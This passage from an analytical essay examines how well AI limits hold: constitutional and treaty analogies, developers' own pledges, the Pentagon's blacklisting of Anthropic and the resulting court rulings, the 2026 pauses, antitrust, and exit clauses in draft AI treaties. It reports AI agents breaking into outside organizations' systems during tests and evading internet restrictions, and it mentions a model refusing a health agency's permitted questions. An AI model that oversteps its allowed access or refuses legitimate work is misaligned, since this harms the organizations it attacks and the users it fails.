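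Levinson argues that institutions can become entrenched politically as well as legally. People need some agreed way to choose leaders and pass laws, and nobody can replace it without persuading many others to switch at the same time. Parties, officials and businesses also adapt to the existing system and would lose by abandoning it. A group that loses one vote may accept the result because it expects to win others under the same rules. Levinson says these pressures protect institutional structures better than particular policies, because a structure governs many future decisions and no group knows which of them it will lose.

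Elkins and colleagues argue that a clear constitutional text makes it easier for citizens to resist unlawful acts together, because it defines the violation for everyone. A citizen who resists alone gains nothing, so each will stay quiet unless others seem likely to join in. Chafetz, in a reply to Levinson, argues that people may also obey because they feel a moral duty to accept their community's decisions.

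The cases above give only limited support to the claim that structures last longer than policies. The unanimity rule in the Articles and the vetoes in Cyprus were both structures, since they set out who decides, and both failed. The slave-trade clause protected a particular policy and held until its end date. Levinson's reasons still help explain the failures. Greek Cypriots could see which community would gain and which would lose if the vetoes were removed, so uncertainty about future votes gave them little reason to accept the vetoes. An AI limit would have a similar weakness if it always restrained the same companies or the same branch of the armed forces, because they could not expect to gain from it later.

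### Where the analogy with treaties fails

Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue in *Law for States* that constitutional law shares the features that make international law look doubtful, since both try to bind the state and nothing stands above the state to enforce them. Lawyers often treat treaties as weaker law than constitutions because the international system has no central legislature or hierarchy of courts. Levinson developed the comparison between constitutional and international law in his book *Law for Leviathan* (2024).

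Constitutional limits are a useful comparison, but they usually have courts and a working government behind them. Germany's Constitutional Court could cancel 60 billion euros of borrowing because officials, banks and parliament all accepted that its ruling settled the matter. No court could cancel the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Cyprus had a constitutional court, but its rulings had little effect once the two communities stopped accepting them. Courts therefore make a limit much stronger only while the main political groups still want to live under the same state.

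A constitutional limit is also harder to escape than even a tightly drafted treaty. A state can leave most arms treaties on a few months' notice, but a province, party or company cannot withdraw from the constitution by giving notice. Opponents of the limit have to win an election, obtain an amendment, persuade a court, or break the law openly.

A constitution binds only the country that adopts it. Under a treaty that caps compute, a country that cheats risks its rival abandoning the cap too. If a country wrote the cap into its own constitution instead, it would be bound whatever its rivals did, and its compliance would not secure any restraint from them in return. Germany and Japan both loosened their constitutional limits in response to states that those limits had never bound.

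An AI limit written into both the American and Chinese constitutions would be better protected in the American one. American courts can strike down laws that violate the constitution, while Chinese courts cannot. Three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment to the US constitution. In China, the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency from the constitution in March 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2.

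## Limits AI developers set for themselves

AI developers can rewrite most of their own policies alone, whereas even the easiest constitution to amend requires a vote in a legislature. The developers' main commitments differ in who else, if anyone, has a say in changing them.

| Commitment | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project, 2018 | OpenAI | Nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI has never publicly invoked it |
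| OpenAI's ban on military use | OpenAI | OpenAI, against its customers | OpenAI dropped it in January 2024 |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Google | Nobody outside Google | Google dropped it in February 2025 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, for itself | Nobody | Some companies missed the first deadline |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Anthropic's board | Nobody outside Anthropic | Anthropic made it conditional in February 2026 |
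| Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude | Anthropic and the Pentagon together | Anthropic, through contract law | Anthropic kept them, and the Pentagon blacklisted it |
| White House accord, 2026 | The signatories | Nobody | No serious test yet |

State law has begun to make some company policies enforceable. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation. A developer may still change its framework, but must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

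### Promises that one company can rewrite

OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of principles, addressed the danger of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, so outsiders can hardly tell whether it is keeping the promise.

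OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models until 10 January 2024. The Intercept reported that OpenAI had deleted those words, although it still forbade customers to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted to permit national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of 2024, it had partnered with the arms maker Anduril on defence against drones.

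Google's weapons pledge lasted more than six years. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises on 4 February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

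Neither company broke its rule while the rule stood, so critics could complain but had nothing to enforce.

Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Each promised to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. The companies set their own thresholds, so two of them could release equally dangerous models and both comply. They promised to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve companies with such policies later that year.

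Anthropic had made a more demanding promise before Seoul, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Its board could change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time magazine that a unilateral commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new version also added regular public reports on risk, from which outsiders may learn more about Anthropic's models.

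### The Pentagon's demand

On the same day, the US government gave Anthropic an ultimatum over a different kind of limit, the restrictions in its contracts for military use of Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, and it had no means of its own to detect a breach because it could not see how the department used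 the model.

In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include a clause allowing all lawful uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each of the two limits. He argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a ban on unlawful uses would not protect Americans from them. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He told the department that these proposals were based on knowledge of how the models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess its operations. He also offered several times to help it move to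 another supplier.

Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum of 2 March and in later court declarations. He objected to terms that constrained the department more than the law did. He also claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, citing its leaders' statement at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

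Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supports the department on this point. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thinks commanders face too much uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful military uses.

The two sides disagreed about who should set the limit. A clause that permits every lawful use lets Congress, the president and the courts set it, and they can loosen it without the developer's consent. A specific prohibition in the contract stays fixed until both parties change it, but it gives an unelected company some influence over how the country fights.

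### The government's measures

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

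Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or other company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

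Several agencies cut off access within hours. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said that its contract also excluded domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". The deal allowed the department to replace Anthropic quickly, so Anthropic's refusal did less to limit how the armed forces used AI in general.

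### Two rulings on the same facts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no hearing beforehand. The statute before her, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so.

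Lin based much of her reasoning on the department's own conduct. It had accepted the same two limits for two years and had given Anthropic a high security clearance. It had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, because the company has no access to a model once the department has deployed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to choose another supplier.

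The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the other statute and refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". American forces were then at war with Iran. At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that if the department distrusted the model, it could simply stop buying it.

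On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The second statute covers tampering by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. The court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to the Associated Press report in myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the second statute as also requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

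The D.C. Circuit majority did not dispute the California ruling on the first statute, but the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that Anthropic's contract position alone would not have led to the sanctions. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the D.C. Circuit found the designation was prompted by the company's refusal of a contract term and not by its public advocacy. The court also treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure as a harmless error.

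Some of the majority's evidence looks weak compared with the California record. The majority relied on an episode in which Claude refused questions from researchers at a health agency, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. It also relied on Anthropic's supposed objection to a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that he had none. The majority's broader point doesn't depend on either episode. A developer shapes what its model will refuse, and an army that discovers a refusal in combat may have no time to switch to another model.

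### Where the dispute stands

The two rulings can both take effect. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all dealings with Anthropic, but the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

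Neither side has moved. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions are much wider than the two Lin found in dispute. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", though CNBC had reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

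Anthropic has kept its two limits for nine months, under heavier direct pressure than any other developer has faced over a published limit. The company could bear the consequences, partly because Lin's injunction stopped the widest measures. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have given in.

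The D.C. Circuit's decision, if it stands, will make such refusals riskier. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that the government could use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that keeps a limit would risk losing both its own contract and its place in other contractors' defence work. Companies with no limits on military use would not face this risk, so the ruling gives them a commercial reason not to adopt any.

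### Boards, trusts and shareholders

Some developers have tried to make their commitments harder to abandon by writing them into their ownership structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control when OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and to stop the company, but the company's staff and main investor could take the work elsewhere.

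OpenAI planned in 2024 to end its nonprofit's control of its business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A restructuring completed on 28 October 2025 made the business a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 percent of it and Microsoft about 27 percent. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model.

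Other shareholders probably cannot take these powers away without the Foundation's consent, because Delaware law generally gives a class of shares a separate vote on amendments that would remove its special rights. But the Foundation could agree to give them up, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board. The main outside check is the two attorneys general, who can enforce the nonprofit's charitable purpose and the promises OpenAI made to them in 2025, including those about safety decisions.

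Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that have no financial value but let it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic called this a safeguard in case the experimental structure failed, but it also means that the investors the Trust is meant to counterbalance could remove it if nearly all of them agreed.

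Listing on the stock market makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation need at least 2 percent of its shares to sue the directors for neglecting its public purpose. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. But directors have a lot of discretion in weighing the public purpose against profit, and a court would be unlikely to rule that the public purpose requires them to pause training.

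Both structures let somebody insist on a limit, but neither requires them to. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause while the Trust was in place, so either the trustees accepted the change or they could not prevent it. An entrenched board protects a limit only as long as its members believe in it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own work in the summer of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations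 during badly configured tests. It stopped outside hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after more incidents, by pausing training of its most capable models and any other use in which they operate software tools. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to an agent that evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

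These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without a law or a treaty. They are weaker evidence that limits can hold back a company in a race, because each company chose when to stop and what counted as safe enough to continue. OpenAI also had its own reasons to halt systems that had escaped its control and attacked other organizations. The August pause was short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The September decision involved a larger sacrifice, and competitors kept going. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September.

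### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

Amodei proposed a joint approach in three steps in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry should control its pace and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, posted that "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

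Altman matched the step that requires a company to give up the least. Evaluators inside a company can report a danger and embarrass its managers, but their presence alone doesn't delay a release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down on its own under the second step.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments in involving outside auditors, and its signatories include a chipmaker, Nvidia, as well as the main American developers. But its procedures only monitor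 risk and set no level of danger at which a company must hold back a model, and no Chinese developer signed.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Developers defend conditional promises by arguing that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful competitors will release the same systems slightly later, and the company will lose the money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. Anthropic gave this reasoning for its new scaling policy. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its protections stronger than the rival's.

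The argument has merit, since the Pentagon's quick turn to OpenAI shows that a buyer can often find another supplier. But its strength depends on how long the pause is compared with the company's lead. Suppose the safeguards for a new model take three months to build. A developer that is six months ahead can pause and still be three months ahead. A developer with a two-month lead would fall behind, and a policy like Anthropic's would let it continue. Its competitors have no lead, so such a policy would not require them to stop either. All of them might have accepted a joint three-month pause, but their separate pledges produce none, because pledges that depend on having a lead stop binding when the race is closest.

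A promise that depends on competitors' safeguards fails in another way, because a single careless release can trigger the exception. This gives the least careful company the most influence over everyone's standards. If a developer has five rivals and each independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does so and triggers the exception that year is 41 percent.

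A company could also use the argument about a lone pause to justify abandoning any limit that slows it down, since some competitor will nearly always be close behind. The argument also leaves out the leader's own effect on the race, since each release shows competitors what is possible and pressures them to respond. Conditional promises make more sense when they tighten limits, as with Altman's pledge on evaluators. One company acts first and the other follows, and neither has to wait for the other to be certain.

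### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law makes it risky for developers to agree to pause together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to limit output especially severely. A joint decision to delay better products could look like an agreement of this kind. Each company may still lawfully decide to pause for its own reasons, even after reading that a rival has done so.

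A good motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition is harmful. The government also has reason to be suspicious of joint restraint. In 1969 it accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls while claiming to cooperate on developing them, and the companies settled.

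Official approval does not by itself shield an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. Oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known of and encouraged their scheme, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1940. A president's presence at the signing of the White House accord would therefore not protect a later agreement among the signatories to slow down.

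The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing information about a dangerous flaw or admitting outside evaluators is fairly safe because it doesn't restrict anyone's output. Agreeing on a release date or a ceiling on training is much riskier, and OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a rival would raise similar questions if the two companies agreed to it together. Antitrust law therefore discourages the joint commitments that would require the largest sacrifice.

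Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by exempting the companies or by imposing the limit itself, since they would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, already offers a narrower route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when it finds a direct threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. To use it for an AI pause, the administration would have to believe that slower development was good for national defence, but on the day the companies signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

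## Exit and amendment clauses in AI treaties and drafts

Competition law would not stop AI companies from slowing down together if a treaty obliged their governments to order it. Whether the limit lasted would then depend on those governments, and partly on the treaty's rules on duration, withdrawal and amendment. The only general AI treaty that governments have signed, the Council of Europe's convention, does not address the hardest questions, and researchers have given more detailed answers.

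The fullest draft comes from staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. It exists in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses most of the same text but gives control of the agreement to different governments. Finke proposes a shorter agreement, outlining its terms but not drafting the articles.

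| Text | Duration | How a party leaves | Who can change the main terms | If parties are at war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | No end date | About 3 months' notice, no reason needed | All parties | No rule, and national defence is outside its scope |
| MIRI draft, book version | Unlimited | 12 months' notice, extraordinary events, surrender of chips | All parties | No rule |
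| MIRI draft, paper version | Unlimited | The same | The United States and China, acting together | No rule |
| Finke's proposal, 2026 | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | 4 months' notice, extraordinary events | The parties, who agree later on when to relax the limits | No rule |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention, which governments began signing in September 2024, requires parties to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies.

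A party can leave the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence at any time by notifying the Council's secretary general. For an amendment to take effect, the committee representing the member governments must approve it and then every party must accept it. The convention is hard to amend and easy to leave, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but unlike that treaty, it does not require a departing government to claim that something extraordinary has happened.

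Few governments would need to leave the convention because of rivalry. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. It also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security, provided they respect international law, and it exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. Article 16 requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium, but leaves the decision to that party. The exclusions cover the uses that states in a rivalry would most want to keep, so the convention is a shallow commitment in Downs and colleagues' sense.

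### Who controls the MIRI agreement

Both versions of the MIRI draft prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research, to prevent better training methods from weakening the cap. Scher and colleagues point out that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals about two years of ordinary progress.

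The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest when governments might lift the restrictions, for example once researchers have a multi-year record of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Those suggestions are in the paper's discussion, not the treaty articles, so a government that thought the danger had passed would have to persuade the others to amend or end the agreement.

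In the book version, an amendment to the main text requires every party's acceptance. If the treaty's executive council recommends the change, it takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members.

The treaty's wording and institutions are protected by a unanimity rule, but the cap on training is much easier to change. The head of the treaty's technical staff can alter it immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If the council cannot agree within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise or lower the cap, and no great power has a veto.

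The paper version starts with a council of two, the United States and China, and each can veto any change. Together they can also amend the articles, while the other parties may only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues think a small council can act faster and that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That protection works if only one of the two wants a higher cap, but no other party could stop them if both did. Either could also block a reduction once the thirty days had passed.

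Consensus creates a bigger problem for enforcement. In the paper version, the whole council must agree to a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data center. Either could probably also veto a finding that it had broken the rules. In the book version, a majority can order an inspection. Scher and colleagues would let the two countries check on each other independently, using their intelligence agencies and everything the technical staff collect. That might reveal cheating, but each government would be acting on its own evidence, which the accused country could dismiss.

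### Leaving without chips

A party can leave either version on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. This part of the clause follows older arms treaties. During the notice period, however, the departing state must also help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to places the council approves or make them permanently unusable. Because one rack of modern AI servers can exceed the 16-chip limit, the state would also lose most of the hardware its companies use to run existing, permitted models.

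A government that wants to leave in order to build more powerful AI would gain nothing by following the exit procedure, because it would have to give up the machines it needs. Its realistic choices are to stay or to break the treaty, either secretly or by expelling the inspectors.

After expelling them, a country with 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's cap in about seven hours and a hundred times the cap in 29 days. The twelve-month notice period would be irrelevant because the state would have finished a very large training run before most sanctions took effect.

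The surrender clause still has some use. North Korea could claim that its withdrawal had released it from its nuclear promises, but a state that left the MIRI agreement and kept its chips would plainly be in breach. The other parties would not have to argue about whether its reasons for withdrawing were genuine. The clause might also work against a small country that imports its chips and objects to the inspections or the expense. That country would risk sanctions by keeping chips it could not replace, but it is also among the least likely to build superintelligence.

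States have given up dangerous equipment before, usually in return for something. Ukraine transferred the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia by 1996 for compensation and security assurances, and Russia attacked it in 2014. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state would get in return only a better chance of avoiding attack.

Scher and colleagues concede that their terms go beyond any precedent they could readily find, and that North Korea kept building weapons despite sanctions. They argue that barriers to leaving are necessary anyway, because one departure could lead others to join a race. Members would also get access to AI chips, which they would deny to outsiders. That incentive is strong for most countries, but weaker for China as its own chipmakers improve, and weaker still for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

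The paper mentions some stronger barriers that the draft does not adopt, including devices that would let each side switch off the other's chips, and data centers in third countries, which could confiscate the hardware if its owner left the treaty. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that letting countries keep their chips leaves little time to respond to a sudden breach. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accepted the greater risk so that people could go on using existing AI.

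### Force against a former party

Because a state might refuse to surrender its chips, the agreement depends heavily on Article XII. Under that article, a party may take "protective actions" against any state if there is credible evidence that the state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the limits. These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. Under Article XV, a state that leaves the agreement can still face them.

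The draft restricts these actions. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex or permanently occupy territory. The executive council reviews each action afterwards. In the paper version, however, the United States or China could probably veto a finding against itself.

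The draft's legal basis for using force is doubtful. The UN Charter prohibits force between states, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorizes it. The draft relies on self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. A training run is not an armed attack, and months or years could pass before it produced a system able to harm another country. The draft therefore depends on a doctrine of preventive force, which most governments reject. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

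Consent is a better argument, since a state that joined the agreement would have accepted Article XII in advance. Treaty law also allows some terms to continue after a party leaves, if the treaty provides for it. But a government can normally withdraw its permission for foreign military action on its territory, and lawyers dispute whether an earlier government can give that permission irrevocably. Duties under the Charter also prevail over duties under any other treaty. Turkey relied on a treaty right to take action when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and the legality of the invasion is still contested. The argument from consent fails for a country that never joined.

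Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Article XII, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly made by the United States and Israel, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. These cases show that governments sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that they have a legal right to do so. Scher and colleagues also cite the Security Council resolution that followed North Korea's 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. That resolution imposed sanctions but did not authorize force.

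The Security Council could lawfully authorize a strike on a data center, but the United States or China could veto it. The Council could therefore authorize force only against countries that have no veto and are not protected by a country that has one.

The drafters reply that states will use force in extreme cases whatever a treaty says, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and lets the treaty restrain it. This argument is plausible for a small country with a single secret data center. Between the two leading powers, an attack would risk nuclear war. The draft tries to reduce that risk by having the parties promise not to treat protective actions as aggression or retaliate against them. The target would have to keep that promise while another country was destroying its data centers, which is a lot to expect of any government. The article may also discourage countries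 from joining.

### War between the parties

Neither version of the MIRI draft specifies what happens to the agreement if its parties go to war for a reason that Article XII does not cover. Finke's outline has no wartime rule either, although he describes the one in the nuclear ban treaty. The International Law Commission advised drafters to deal with this question. An AI treaty needs an answer more than most, because it is unclear whether a treaty capping compute belongs among the kinds that continue during war.

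A war would damage the paper version most. Its council acts only by consensus, so if the United States and China were fighting each other, they probably couldn't approve an inspection or extend an emergency change to the cap. The book version's larger council could still vote.

The omission is more serious because of Taiwan, which manufactures most of the world's AI chips and is the most likely cause of a war between the two powers. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules by declaration without becoming a party, as it does with nuclear inspections. If a war over the island stopped the agreement's inspections there or scattered its engineers, the parties would lose their record of new chips, which they need to detect secret data centers.

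### Finke's five-year term

Finke starts from less ambitious assumptions than MIRI. In his scenario the NATO countries and China sign a compute cap, some less advanced countries stay out, and no government has a technical means of stopping another's training. States would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The cap would apply for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for raising it safely. Those conditions would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties agreed on the conditions, they would raise the cap in steps as the conditions were met. If they had not agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two more years or let it end.

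Finke postpones the conditions because nobody knows how to write good ones yet. A council of experts might disagree with governments about how much risk is acceptable. A test of resistance to misuse could be misleading. In one case he cites, no participant in 3,000 hours of private testing got an AI system to give harmful answers to all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the test to the public, several people managed it within five days. A long period without accidents would be weak evidence because the cap would have kept the systems small. Companies would try to satisfy any condition on paper, and someone who wanted to keep the cap might cause an accident.

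Finke models the two stages on the ozone regime. Governments agreed on a general convention in 1985 and adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. He reverses the order, so that the restrictions come first and give the parties time to decide how to relax them.

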